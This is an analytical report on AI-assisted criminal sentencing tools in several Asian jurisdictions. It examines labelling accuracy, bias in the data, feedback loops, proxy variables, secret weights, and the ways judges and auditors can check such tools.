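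*Toward an Integrated Annotation and Inference Platform for Enhancing Justifications* (Huang, Lin and Liu, 2022), presented at the JURIX conference on legal information systems, describes another Taiwanese system, in which people correct labels made by software. The system uses the Judicial Yuan's open collection of about 17.6 million court documents. To study burglary, for example, a researcher would search for that word, and legal experts would remove the documents that don't fit. Software then colours the names of people, places, organisations and so on in the remaining documents, and a person adds, changes or deletes labels.

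The standard software recognises only seven categories, none of them designed for sentencing, so annotators can create new ones, for example for the value of the stolen goods or whether the thief was armed. They can also define a pattern for a set phrase, which the software then finds in other documents. Once the annotators have corrected a batch of documents, the developers train a new model on it, and this model labels the next batch. If the model improves, the annotators have less to correct each time. The software does not run again when someone reopens a corrected document, so it can't overwrite the annotators' corrections.

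Annotators using this method may accept wrong labels because they are already on the screen. If they miss one in the first batch, the next model learns from it and may repeat it. Huang and colleagues had so far used the system on civil cases, and they give no accuracy figures.

### How accurate the labels are

A common test is to have two people label the same text separately and compare the results. Cohen's kappa is a measure that discounts the agreement one would expect by chance:

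kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Xue and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for the law students, which is fairly high. But that figure covers all 159 labels, so agreement might be near-perfect on the defendant's age and much poorer on surrender or self-defence.

*Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for each label. The researchers had two law students label each of 200 descriptions of drunk driving from Slovak judgments. A third person, who had not seen the software's output, settled disagreements to produce the reference labels. The researchers then revised the instructions, defined the categories more clearly and repeated the process. They gave each version of the instructions to a language model, GPT-5.6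 Terra, and compared its labels with the reference labels for that version. The model recorded 52% of the values correctly with the first instructions and 70% with the revised ones.

| Fact in the judgment | Correct, first instructions | Correct, revised instructions | Kappa between two runs of the model | Kappa between model and reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of vehicle | 91% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
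| Substance used | 40% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Refused a test | 51% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Licence status | 28% | 66% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Reason for the police check | 22% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Under the revised instructions (the last two columns), two runs of the model agreed with each other on licence status far more than they agreed with the reference labels, so the model often made the same mistake twice. A judge who reran the tool and got the same label would learn little about whether it was right.

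For the type of vehicle, the two students agreed in 80% of the cases in the first round, but kappa was only 0.39. By the formula above, they would have agreed in about 68% of the cases by chance, presumably because most of the vehicles were cars.

The 70% does not apply directly to a sentencing tool. Knap and colleagues extracted facts about the offence, and not all of them affect the sentence. They also ran the model with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more, but they used only judgments with a single offence, and cases with several are probably harder. The revised instructions may not account for all of the improvement, because the students had more practice by the second round.

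In a second experiment, on cases of driving despite a ban, the researchers asked specific questions with fixed answer formats, and the model did much better. Its kappa with the reference labels was 0.95 for the length of the ban and 0.98 for the date of the offence, but only 0.08 for additional traffic violations, which courts rarely mention. The students had trouble with these too. In 18 of their 21 disagreements, one student had marked a violation and the other had overlooked it.

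Before software can label facts, it also has to find the right part of the judgment. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), by several of the same researchers, tested ways of finding the passage that describes the crime as the court established it. The best combination of pattern matching and a language model matched the human annotators in 92% of cases. In the other 8%, even a perfect labelling program might label the wrong text or only part of the right text.

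A single accuracy figure can mislead when a label is rare. Chih and Hou (2025), in *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible*, trained a language model to recognise three kinds of reasoning in Taiwanese criminal judgments, including the application of a legal rule to the facts. They report an accuracy of about 70%, but elsewhere in the paper they report over 90% recall (the share of the relevant passages that the model found) and about 80% precision (the share of the passages it picked out that were relevant). These figures are inconsistent, because 145 of the 488 paragraphs in their data on the application of rules were relevant, and with that mix, 90% recall and 80% precision would give an accuracy of about 90%. A program that labelled every paragraph irrelevant would be about 70% accurate without finding any of the relevant paragraphs.

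The same caution applies to the accuracy of over 98% that Jin and colleagues report from a sample check of their extracted features. If this is the share of all features that were right, the remaining 2% could still mean one or two mistakes among the 82 features in each judgment. If it is the share of factors reported as present that really were present, it doesn't count missed factors. A court should ask a supplier for the recall and precision for each sentencing factor, and the number of cases behind them.

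Lin and colleagues tested how accurately they could predict sentences when software labelled the judgments instead of people. They defined 21 labels for robbery and extortion and marked 140 judgments by hand. With these labels, their robbery predictions had a correlation of 0.954 with the real sentences, where 1 would be perfect, and a typical error of about 11 months. With automatic labels on the other 1,973 judgments, the correlation fell to 0.085 and the typical error rose to 112 months. The average robbery sentence in the hand-labelled cases was about 67 months.

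Bad labels can't explain the whole collapse. The two tests used different judgments, and the automatic version left out most of the detailed labels because the software had done poorly on them. Predictions from the words in the court's findings of fact also became almost useless, even though the software was fairly good at finding those passages. The software dates from 2012, so its results don't show what language models can do now. But the experiment is a good reason to ask whether a supplier measured its tool's accuracy with human labels or with the automatic labels that the court would get.

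### Five kinds of error and what they cost

Software can miss a factor when the court words it unusually. A Chinese judge may use the legal term for confession, 坦白, or may write that the defendant voluntarily made incriminating statements. Software that searches only for the legal term will miss the second version. A language model is better at recognising paraphrases, but the Slovak results suggest that it can still miss facts that courts rarely mention.

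Software can also add a factor that isn't there. Chih and Hou quote a Taiwanese judgment about a driver whose licence had expired before an accident but had never been suspended or revoked. The court decided that failing to renew a licence was an administrative matter and not "driving without a licence", so it did not increase the sentence. Software that found the words "driving without a licence" in this judgment could easily record an aggravating factor that the court had expressly rejected.

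Sometimes a tool identifies the right factor but records the wrong value. One driver in the Slovak data had breath alcohol readings of 1.27 milligrams per litre at 22:08 and 1.09 at 22:42. A tool with a single field for breath alcohol needs a rule for which reading to use. If it takes the last number in the passage, it records the lower one. A judge who only checks that the recorded number appears in the file would not notice the problem, because both readings are there.

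Double counting can happen even when every label is true. In the Judicial Yuan's *Judicial Weekly*, Wen, a judge of the Taiwan High Court, gives the example of a defendant who names accomplices. If this leads to their arrest and the law grants a reduction for it, the judge should not count the cooperation again under the defendant's conduct after the offence. If it doesn't lead to an arrest and the reduction therefore doesn't apply, the judge may count it there. Suppose the reduction takes a 60-month sentence down to 42. A tool that then takes off another 10% for "cooperation" would suggest 37.8 months, giving the defendant about four more months off for cooperation that had already earned a reduction.

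In cases with several defendants, software can assign a factor to the wrong person. One defendant may have surrendered while the police had to catch another, and a tool that labels the document as a whole cannot record that difference. Xue and colleagues found more than one defendant in 34% of their judgments and more than one crime in 43%, so they linked each label to the person and the crime it belonged to. *ChJGBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write Chinese judgments, similarly requires the model that extracts charges to list them separately under each defendant's name.

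How much an error changes the suggested sentence depends on the factor. If the user in the Little Judge Bao sample forgets to tick a mitigating factor worth 20 percentage points, the reduction falls from 60% to 40% and the suggested sentence rises by more than a year, from 27–28 months to 40–42. On a platform that issues deviation warnings, the same mistake could trigger an alert against a judge who had correctly chosen 28 months.

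Under the Korean guidelines as Lee models them, the program compares the number of special aggravating factors with the number of special mitigating ones. With one of each, the case stays in the basic range, which for one class of drunk driving is a fine of 5 to 8 million won. If the software misses the mitigating factor, the count becomes one to zero and the case moves into the aggravated range, regardless of how important the missed fact was.

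### Why past judgments are hard to label

A judge's mention of a fact doesn't prove that it affected the sentence. In the Judicial Yuan's *Judicial Weekly* of 1 August 2025, Wen describes the typical reasons in a Taiwanese fraud case. After describing the crime at length, the judge adds that the defendant has a college education, works in property management, earns a certain amount a month, is divorced and has no dependants. The judge then gives the sentence "in view of all the circumstances", without explaining whether the divorce or the job made any difference. According to Wen, most Taiwanese judgments still give reasons of this kind.

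Some judges now arrange the facts under the headings of Article 57 of the Criminal Code, which lists what a court must consider in sentencing. This makes the facts easier for software to find. But Wen points out that these judgments still don't show whether each fact counted for the defendant, against the defendant or not at all. An annotator can therefore record "divorced" correctly without knowing whether it was a sentencing factor.

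Even where a fact did count, it may be unclear whether it made the sentence heavier or lighter. Wen recommends sample reasons from a handbook on pre-sentence assessment, which treat very little schooling as a possible reason for less blame and professional training in a relevant field as a reason for more. A previous conviction can increase blame if it was for a similar offence but may not if the offence was unrelated, so the label "previous conviction" is too vague unless it also records the type of offence. Taiwanese guidance on these questions isn't binding, and Wen notes that judges differ on how to classify the same fact, so two annotators may disagree even if both read carefully.

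A study of 75 Chinese criminal judgments found sufficient reasons for the sentence in only 27, or 36%. Many courts list the mitigating and aggravating factors and then announce the term. When the defendant has pleaded guilty and accepted punishment, the court may write only that the prosecutor's recommendation is appropriate. The label "confession" may be correct, but neither a person nor a program can tell from the judgment how many months the confession took off the sentence. A tool has to estimate that by comparing many cases, and the estimate will be poor if courts often leave out the facts that affected the sentence.

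Facts that a judgment doesn't mention are also hard to label. Some judgments state that the victim forgave the defendant, some state that the victim did not, and many don't mention forgiveness. Xue and colleagues treat forgiveness as missing information when a judgment doesn't mention it. They label an unmentioned fact "no" only if Chinese courts almost always record it when it is present, as with a counterclaim by the defendant. A program that assumed "no forgiveness" whenever a judgment didn't mention it would count some forgiven defendants as unforgiven, and forgiveness would seem less important than it was, as in the confession example above.

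Judgments also contain material that does not describe the court's own decision. *The Judge Variable* (2025) tested annotators on child custody rulings and found a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.89 for appeal rulings but only 0.64 for trial rulings. The trial rulings often recounted earlier decisions, some of which another court had since reversed. In a criminal judgment, an annotator could mistake the prosecutor's claim for the court's finding.

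Researchers can label arguments as well as facts. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) sets out how to mark the arguments in Chinese judgments and the connections between them. This could separate a confession that the court used to justify a lower sentence from one it merely mentioned, but only if the judge wrote down the connection. Better written explanations in new judgments would help more. Wen has written structured reasons since 2023, first setting a range for the crime itself and then explaining what each personal circumstance changes. This took longer at first, but Wen says it stopped being a burden after a few cases because the earlier texts could serve as templates.

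### Checking the labels

A judge can rarely correct the labels on thousands of past judgments, but can more easily check the labels on the current case. The order of the checks matters because each one depends on the one before.

The judge should start by tracing every label to its source passage, the check that existing designs support best. Knap and colleagues' software copies out the supporting words, finds them in the original text and gives them an identifying number, so the reader can go from a recorded value to the place it came from. If the model invented the quotation, the program should fail to find it. Lee's split screen is meant to make the same check quick. With Little Judge Bao, a user who ticks a factor would have to note the page number separately.

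Next, the judge has to confirm that the fact was proved or admitted, because a highlighted passage may be only an allegation. Lee's program reads police and prosecution documents, and an interrogation record can contain the suspect's excuses as well as admissions. *ChJGBench* has its extracting model leave out charges that the final judgment does not adopt. That works for a finished judgment, but in a case awaiting sentence the judge still has to make some of the findings. Software can mark a passage as the prosecutor's claim or the defendant's statement, but it can't determine which is true. This step can easily become a formality. Wen writes that Taiwanese courts usually check personal details by asking the defendant a few brief questions about education, work, income and family, and look no further.

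A proved fact must also meet the legal definition of the factor. A previous conviction does not automatically make someone a recidivist under Chinese law, and in the Taiwanese case above an expired licence did not make the driver unlicensed. In Lee's example, the crash into the barrier may well be proved, but the judge or prosecutor still has to decide whether it amounts to a high risk to public traffic safety. The contradiction check in that design would stop a case labelled both high-risk and very low-risk, but it would not detect a wrong label that is consistent with the others. A tool could help by displaying the legal definition next to the passage. The judge should also look for two labels that describe the same conduct, because both can meet their definitions and still lead to double counting.

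Omissions are harder to find, because there is no label to click on. The judge has to check the file and the hearing for facts missing from the list, particularly mitigating ones that the prosecution had no reason to record. Software could help with this more than it does. While developing their categories, Knap and colleagues had a language model pick out the information in each description that no existing label covered. A sentencing tool could show the judge such passages. It could also run a second, different model and flag disagreements, though both models can miss the same fact.

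*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) uses a language model to score lists of sentencing factors. A list loses points for including unsupported, irrelevant or misleading factors and for leaving out important ones. The researchers compared the model's scores with those of human experts. A court could use such scores to decide which cases need a closer look, but the judge would still have to read the file even when the score is good.

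Finally, both parties should be able to correct the list. The defence may know that the compensation arrived last week, or that this defendant surrendered and not the brother. The prosecution may know of a conviction that the software missed. In Lee's design the prosecutor confirms the factors, so a court would have to add a step for the defence. Taiwanese procedure already has a place for it. Since 2023, the presiding judge has had to invite the parties to indicate how they will prove the facts relevant to the sentence, and they then argue about the sentence separately from guilt. Wen finds these arguments thin because there is so little evidence to discuss. A printed list of labels, with the source of each one, would give the parties something specific to dispute. The court should hand it out before anyone runs the calculation, so that the parties argue about facts, such as whether the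 defendant surrendered, rather than about the suggested number of months.

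## Which past judgments, factors and weights lie behind a suggestion

Even if the judge and both parties have corrected every label on the case, the suggested sentence still depends on choices the developers made before the case arrived. They chose the past judgments the tool works from, the factors it has a field for, and the weights, or at least the method that sets them. The judge sees the combined result of these choices as a number of months.

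### Which cases are in the data

The Malaysian tool drew on cases registered in Sabah and Sarawak from 2014 to 2019, as the Sarawak Tribune's *Sabah, Sarawak courts to use Artificial Intelligence in sentencing* reported at its launch. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank, considered this a rather small dataset by international standards, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia*. The courts began with drug possession in Sabah and sexual offences in Sarawak because they had plenty of data on those offences, the Chief Judge told Liew in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing with the help of AI*. But when courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the tool in mid-2021, they applied it to 20 types of crime. A magistrate there would need to know how many cases from Sabah and Sarawak the tool's suggestions were based on for each type.

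Chinese developers have far more judgments, but the collection has gaps. Almost all Chinese tools use the public database, China Judgments Online. It held 15,540 of the 18,703 criminal cases that Beijing's courts decided in 2020 (83.1%), but 1,172 of the 2,907 that Tibet's courts decided (40.3%). Beijing had about six times as many cases as Tibet, but about thirteen times as many in the database. A national tool that counts every published judgment equally therefore gives Beijing's practice, relative to Tibet's, about twice the influence that its caseload would justify. A tool that uses only local judgments avoids this, but in Tibet it would have just 1,172 cases from that year to cover every offence.

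Courts mostly withhold particular kinds of judgments, such as those in cases involving minors, state secrets or serious corruption by officials, and they have some discretion over the rest. Because the missing judgments aren't a random sample, they can bias the estimates as well as make them less precise. For example, the formula for intentional injury includes a weight for defendants under 18, which may rest on very few judgments because courts don't normally publish cases involving minors.

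Researchers then narrow the collection further. *CAIL2018* (2018), a widely used dataset for training programs to predict judgments, started with 5.7 million criminal documents from the database and ended with about 2.7 million cases. Its developers removed documents without a judgment result, all cases with more than one defendant, and charges that appeared fewer than 30 times. Removing cases with several defendants made prediction easier, but those are the cases where courts most often have to decide who led the crime and who played a minor part, such as keeping watch. A tool trained on the remaining cases therefore has few relevant examples to draw on when it suggests a sentence for an accessory.

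*ChJGBench*, by contrast, deliberately includes more rare charges than plain sampling would have given. It also excludes the briefest judgments by requiring the court's findings and its reasoning to run to more than 100 characters each. Both rules are acceptable for a benchmark, but a supplier who applied them to a sentencing tool would shift its comparisons towards unusual and well-explained cases.

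The mildest cases may never reach a court. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) points out that Chinese prosecutors' decisions not to prosecute become public far less often than their decisions to prosecute. This matters little to a judge who wants to know what convicted defendants received, but more to a prosecutor using a similar tool on a minor offence, because the most similar cases may have ended without a judgment.

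To check the choice of past judgments, a judge can ask the supplier how many the tool uses for this offence, which courts and years they come from, and what the supplier left out. A judge who learns that a suggestion is based on 30 cases from another region knows not to treat it as established practice, but the supplier's answers do not prove that a suggestion is right.

### Overturned cases, old law and harsh campaigns

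An appeal can leave two judgments in the same case. If the supplier keeps both, the tool counts both the sentence that the higher court rejected and its replacement. If the database contains only the trial judgment, the tool counts only the rejected sentence. Linking the two judgments and excluding the first is simple in principle, but a supplier that collects documents in bulk may not do it.

Judgments that were correct when they were made become outdated as the law changes. China amended its Criminal Law eleven times in about twenty years, and judicial interpretations change as well. Lawyers long regarded the self-defence clause as a dead letter, and people who had defended themselves often received severe sentences. After two cases drew public attention, the Supreme People's Court encouraged lower courts to apply the clause more generously. This made the older judgments poor guides without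 any change to the text of the law, so a supplier who removes judgments only when the legislature amends an article would keep them.

Removing old judgments can leave too few new ones. *Leverage Knowledge Graph and Large Language Model for Law Article Recommendation* (2024) collected every public judgment under the eleventh amendment to the Criminal Law that matched the articles it studied. This produced 1,170 judgments covering 85 articles, fewer than 14 per article on average. The paper attributes the shortage to limits on publication for privacy and information security. Chinese courts also published judgments much less consistently before a 2014 rule required them to release most of them, so Hu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without cases filed before that year.

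Judgments from campaigns of deliberately harsh sentencing, known in Chinese as 严打 ("hard action"), are harder to filter out. The central government orders police and prosecutors to act more severely against a type of crime, as it did with organised crime in 2018, and judges impose longer sentences while the campaign lasts. Suppose a tool uses 200 ordinary judgments with an average of 24 months and 100 from a campaign with an average of 36. The overall average is 28 months, so after the campaign ends, the tool still suggests four months more than courts ordinarily gave. Nothing in the individual campaign judgments marks them as unusual. No higher court overturned them, and the law they applied may still be in force.

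A formula that works through the judgments in date order, like that of Jin and colleagues, would gradually move away from the campaign's harsher sentences after the campaign ended. During the campaign, though, it would move toward them and begin to present them as normal. A judge can check for this if the tool shows past cases with their dates. If the 36-month sentences all date from the same eighteen months, the judge should ask what happened then.

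### When suggestions become data

Once courts use a tool, its suggestions influence the judgments that a later version will learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which a model's training data depends on decisions that people made using its earlier predictions.

Suppose that judges, left to themselves, would give 12 months for a certain offence, but the tool mistakenly suggests 15. Each judge ends up somewhere between the two. If *f* is the pull of the suggestion, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the judge always follows it), and the supplier retrains the tool each year on that year's sentences, then

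next suggestion = (1 − f) × 12 + f × current suggestion

With a pull of 0.5, the suggestion falls to 13.5 months after one year and 12.1 after five. The loop slows the correction, but the judges' own views gradually remove the error. With a pull of 0.9, the suggestion is still 13.8 months after five years. With a pull of 1, it stays at 15 permanently. The tool would then predict every sentence perfectly, even though its suggestions were three months too high. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which set out the general mathematics of predictions that change what they predict, describes this kind of equilibrium, in which a model is the best possible fit to data it helped produce.

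The result is worse if the tool makes a fresh error at each retraining. Suppose it misses the same mitigating factor every time, adding one month to the suggestion. With a pull of f, the suggestion settles at 12 + 1/(1 − f) months, which is 14 months for a pull of 0.5 and 22 months for a pull of 0.9. In the second case the average sentence would be 21 months, nine months longer than without the one-month error. Real judges would probably notice the absurd suggestions long before then, and the pull would weaken, but they might not notice an extra two or three months. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which examines how models amplify bias when their own output becomes training data, similarly finds that stability depends on calibration, meaning that the model's predictions match the true proportions on average.

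The loop can also remove the evidence of disagreement. In the earlier example, the ten sentences were 6, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 24 months, and the suggested range was 8 to 12. If the judges in the next ten cases hold the same views but move any sentence that falls outside to the nearest end of the range, the new sentences will run from 8 to 12 months instead of 6 to 24. Anyone who looked only at the new data would conclude that judges agreed closely. There might have been good reasons for the 24-month sentence, but the next judge with such a case won't find a precedent for it.

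Judges can correct the tool by departing from its suggestions. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021), a dissertation on whether New Zealand should adopt a sentencing algorithm, discusses the legal scholar Vincent Chiao's argument that a learning system can update itself when judges depart significantly from its predictions. It would then follow changes in judicial opinion without anyone reprogramming it. Under the formula above, this works if enough judges depart. If most do not, the few departures barely move the average, and a program that discards unusual sentences as outliers would discard some of the departures that should correct it.

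The age of Malaysia's data is an advantage here, because the judgments date from 2014 to 2019 and the tool was first used in February 2020, so its suggestions can't have influenced them. Newer judgments would reflect current practice better, but members of the courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam in August 2021 that magistrates used the system in more than 90% of cases. If that is right, suggestions could have affected most recent sentences for the covered offences.

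A court can keep both advantages if it records in each case whether the judge saw a suggestion, what it was, and ideally what sentence the judge had in mind beforehand. The supplier could then train the tool on those provisional sentences. The court could also sentence a random share of cases without the tool and compare the results. Those defendants would lose nothing they had before the tool was introduced. A judge cannot tell from a single case whether the tool is learning from sentences it influenced, but can ask whether it was trained on sentences passed after its introduction.

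### Factors that stand in for other factors

Sarawak Information Systems, the developer of the Malaysian tool, removed race from the algorithm in response to concerns about bias. The Khazanah Research Institute called such measures valuable but warned that they did not make the system perfect. The tool still uses nationality, occupation and marital status.

Statisticians call a lawful factor a proxy for a forbidden one if it is more common in one group than another and the tool gives it a weight that comes from the difference in how courts treated the groups. Suppose the past judgments cover 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B. For the same conduct, courts gave defendants in group A 10 months and those in group B 12. Employment made no difference to any sentence, but 80 people in group A had a job and only 40 in group B did.

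| | Group A (10 months each) | Group B (12 months each) | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 80 | 40 | 10.7 months |
| Unemployed | 20 | 60 | 11.5 months |

The developer now deletes the group variable from the data. Unemployed defendants in the data received about 25 days more, so the tool gives unemployment a matching weight, although no judge ever lengthened a sentence because of it. The tool's suggestions would average 10.8 months for group A and 11.2 for group B. Deleting the variable has reduced the gap from two months to about ten days, but the remaining gap now looks like the effect of a neutral rule about employment. Unemployed people in group A also get longer suggestions, because of a bias against a group they don't belong to. If the tool also has nationality, marital status and a postcode, it can usually predict a defendant's group more accurately, and more of the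 gap may return.

The developer could do better by keeping the group in the data while calculating the weights. The program would then attribute the two months to the group and give employment a weight of zero. When making suggestions, the tool would treat everyone as belonging to the same group, or to an average of the two. The developer also needs the group data to measure whether suggestions differ between groups. A developer who has erased race from every record can truthfully say that the tool does not use it, but cannot check whether the tool's suggestions differ by race.

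Other factors have a legal purpose but still affect groups unequally. The company behind Little Judge Bao says the tool uses only the factors in official guidelines and leaves out sex and socioeconomic status. But the guidelines reduce sentences for defendants who pay compensation, which is easier for wealthy defendants. The reduction also encourages offenders to repair the harm. Previous convictions raise a similar problem if the police stop one group more often than another for the same behaviour. In both cases, the program could weigh the factor exactly as the law intends, and changing the program would not settle whether the law should accept the unequal effect.

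For each personal field, the judge can ask what legal reason connects it to the sentence for this offence. Marital status is hard to justify in a drug possession case. If the reason is that the defendant has children to support, the tool should have a field for dependants instead. Employment may affect whether someone can pay a fine, but that does not justify a longer prison term. Judges have reason to be suspicious of a field without a good legal justification, even if nobody can prove that it acts as a proxy.

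It also helps to know which fields a tool uses, but accounts of the Malaysian tool differ. The Chief Judge's list, as reported by Liew, includes gender and past acquittals but not criminal record or drug quantity. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the tool uses both of the latter. The developers may have changed the fields, the fields may vary by offence, or "acquittals" could be a slip for "convictions". If "acquittals" is correct, the tool takes account of charges that a court rejected, and a defence lawyer would want to know whether they lengthen the suggested sentence.

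### The fact without a field

Zhao Chunhua's case, mentioned earlier as an example of a harsh but consistent sentence, depended on a fact that a list of factors could easily omit. Police seized nine guns at her stall in Tianjin, open since August 2016, and classified six as real firearms under the national standard. She pleaded guilty, and a district court sentenced her to three and a half years on 27 December, as Shine's *Shooting gallery owner given three-year suspended sentence* records. A month later an appeal court reduced this to three years, suspended for three years, and she went free. It upheld the conviction but took into account her remorse and her lack of intent to endanger public safety, according to China Daily's *Shooting gallery owner's case used to push for rule change* (2017).

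A simple tool for this offence would probably ask for the number and type of guns, previous convictions, and whether the defendant pleaded guilty. The user could answer every question correctly and still leave out that the guns were there to pop balloons. The suggested sentence would then resemble those given to people who kept six guns for other purposes. A neural network trained on thousands of such cases would not help, because it could only use the facts it received. A language model given the whole file would have the fact about the balloons, but it might not give that fact enough weight.

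The problem arose before sentencing, from the legal definition of a gun, and legal experts hoped the case would lead to a change in that definition. The appeal court reached a far more lenient result without any change in the law, by giving weight to a fact that the definition left out.

Zhao's case also shows how a later tool could learn the wrong lesson from an appeal. For each case, *CAIL2018* extracts the articles of law, the charge and the prison term. A record with only those fields would show that the appeal reduced Zhao's sentence from 42 months to 36. It would leave out the much greater change, from prison to freedom, because it would not show that the court had suspended the term.

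Developers can add a field for harmless purpose, but the next unusual case will involve a different fact. The Malaysian courts accept this limitation. Their AI committee told Mohd Nizam that it had built the system around the factors lawyers most often plead for the drug offence and hoped to include more over time. A list of common factors is a sensible start for routine cases, but it is least complete in cases where the defendant most needs individual attention. Before opening the tool, the judge can write down the facts that seem most important to the sentence, then check whether the tool has a field for each. The suggestion does not reflect any fact without a field, so the judge has to decide independently how that fact affects the sentence.

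### Weights behind a trade secret

Chinese companies usually treat their algorithms as trade secrets and refuse to disclose them, even to the courts that use them. A judge may see a field for compensation without knowing whether compensation shortens the suggested sentence by two months, by ten, or not at all. Secrecy can also hide factors that have no field. For example, the software might take the defendant's sex from the case file because it makes predictions more accurate.

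In Malaysia, the developer is a state government firm, but the AI committee confirmed to Mohd Nizam that the model was confidential. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise about the tool's components from what the magistrate disclosed in the first reported judgment. They discuss two standard methods. Linear regression adds up weighted factors to produce a number, such as months in prison, while logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, such as prison instead of a fine. A defence lawyer would challenge each method differently, but would first have to guess which one the court had used.

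The committee told Mohd Nizam that the judiciary planned to own the model in future, so that defendants could see how it works. Ownership would remove the legal obstacle, but a technical one would remain. *Beyond black boxes and biases* notes that AI systems weigh all the elements of a sentence at once, which makes the weighting hard to assess or challenge.

Even if the model is secret, the judge can run the case again with one input changed. Little Judge Bao makes this easy, and the sample result described earlier is a good one to test. The program cut a baseline of 67 to 70 months by 60%, the maximum, for a guilty plea, a confession and compensation, without showing how much each factor contributed. Suppose that, unknown to the user, the program allows 30% for the plea, 20% for the confession and 20% for the compensation, then caps the 70% total at 60%.

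| Factors ticked | Reduction applied | Suggested sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plea, confession, compensation | 60% (cut from 70%) | 26.8–28 months |
| Plea, confession | 50% | 33.5–35 months |
| Plea, compensation | 50% | 33.5–35 months |
| Plea only | 30% | 46.9–49 months |

Compensation has a weight of 20% throughout, but in the full case only half of that counts because of the limit. If the judge unticks compensation in that case, the sentence rises by about seven months, which suggests a weight of 10%. If the judge unticks the confession first and then compensation, the second step adds about fourteen months. The judge should therefore try a factor both with and without the others. The program also lets the judge type in a different percentage, but this would not reveal the weight or the effect of the limit, because it only shows what the sentence would be if the judge chose the reduction.

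A judge has to be more careful with a tool that shows only the result. In another example with invented figures, the tool runs five times on a drug case involving an unemployed foreign defendant.

| Run | Employment | Nationality | Suggested sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real case) | Unemployed | Foreign | 10 months |
| 2 (repeated) | Unemployed | Foreign | 10 months |
| 3 | Employed | Foreign | 10 months |
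| 4 | Unemployed | Malaysian | 9 months |
| 5 | Employed | Malaysian | 7 months |

The second run checks whether the tool gives the same answer to the same case, although one repetition can't rule out occasional variation. After the third run, the judge might conclude that employment doesn't matter. The last two runs show that employment takes two months off the suggested sentence, but only for Malaysians. Run 4 is the most useful for the defendant, because it shows that being foreign adds a month to the suggestion. If the judge can find no legal reason for that month, the judge has a specific ground for rejecting it, even though the formula remains secret.

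The test has practical limits. Ten inputs with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, and trying them all at two minutes a run would take about 34 hours. Rounding to whole months can hide an effect of ten days, and a legal minimum can hide a much larger one. Some changes produce implausible defendants, such as a married twelve-year-old, and the tool's suggestions for them mean little. The judge can't change a characteristic that has no field, such as race, and can change facts the software reads from the file only if it allows edits. The tool also has to keep test runs separate from real cases, so that its next version isn't trained on made-up cases.

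The test also does not show where a weight came from. In the proxy example, a judge who switched "unemployed" to "employed" would see the suggested sentence change by 25 days, but could not tell from the tool that this difference came from the unequal treatment of the two groups.

### What needs an outside audit

To find out where those 25 days come from, someone would need the past judgments and each defendant's group. A judge has neither the data nor the time. *Equality before the Law* (2021) shows how much work is involved. It used the 2.6 million criminal cases in the *CAIL2018* collection to measure inconsistency between groups. The study made the groups equal in size, kept back 20% of each dataset for testing, and first checked its measure on artificial data with a controlled level of inconsistency. It then applied the measure to real judgments and used it to compare ways of reducing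 bias.

Language models need similarly broad tests. Hu and colleagues found bias in Gemini Flash 1.5 on 12 of 25 characteristics about the substance of the case and on 20 of 40 about procedure. For GLM 4, a Chinese model, the figures were 8 and 16. A judge who tested only two or three characteristics on one case could easily pick ones that made no difference and be wrongly reassured.

| Question | What one judge can check | What an outside audit can check |
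|---|---|---|
| Are the past judgments suitable? | Dates, courts and appeal history of the cases displayed | Coverage of the whole collection, including overturned and outdated judgments |
| Does the tool learn from its own suggestions? | Whether it uses sentences passed since its introduction | Sentences passed with and without the tool |
| Does a factor act as a proxy? | Whether the field has a legal reason | Suggestions for different groups, and weights recalculated with the group included |
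| Is an important fact missing? | The facts of this case against the list of fields | Facts that judges repeatedly give as reasons for departing |
| Are the weights reasonable? | The effect of changing an input in this case | The model itself, tested on thousands of cases |

One proposal for China is to set up an AI committee within the department of the Supreme People's Court that runs the public database. The committee would consist of experienced judges, with academics as consultants and engineers as assistants. It would mark judgments that had been overturned by higher courts, relied on outdated law, applied the law wrongly or gave no useful reasons, and suppliers would have to exclude them. It would also examine algorithms before courts used them and test their accuracy on model cases. Judges would get a handbook listing the accuracy rate and known risks, and those in areas with large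 minority populations would be told that the data might underrepresent their region. Judges could notify the committee of mistakes through an error-report function.

Marking judgments would deal with most of the problems of old and overturned cases, though reviewing millions of them would be an enormous job. The proposal would also replace the many local systems with a central one, which would make quality control easier but could make some errors harder to notice. Different provincial systems have reportedly produced conflicting results for the same case, which alerts people that one of them may be wrong. The committee would write the instructions for suppliers, select the judgments and test the product, so it would partly be checking its own work.

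Mohd Nizam proposes an Independent Monitor for New Zealand, an idea that several experts had supported for government algorithms more generally. She argues that existing remedies depend too much on individuals. A defendant can ask for the data behind a decision, but probably can't make sense of a complex model, and discrimination law is poorly suited to a pattern that appears only across many cases. The monitor could look for such patterns without waiting for a complaint. It would need access to the model and to records of race or other protected characteristics, including those the developer had removed from the tool.

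Error reports are cheaper and could start at once. The Malaysian courts already regularly ask magistrates how to improve their system. But judges will mostly report suggestions that look wrong, such as five years for a trivial theft. They are unlikely to report an extra 25 days added because a defendant is unemployed, since each suggestion looks reasonable by itself. The reports would be more useful if they included the inputs, the tool's version and the result, so that an auditor could rerun the case and search for similar ones.

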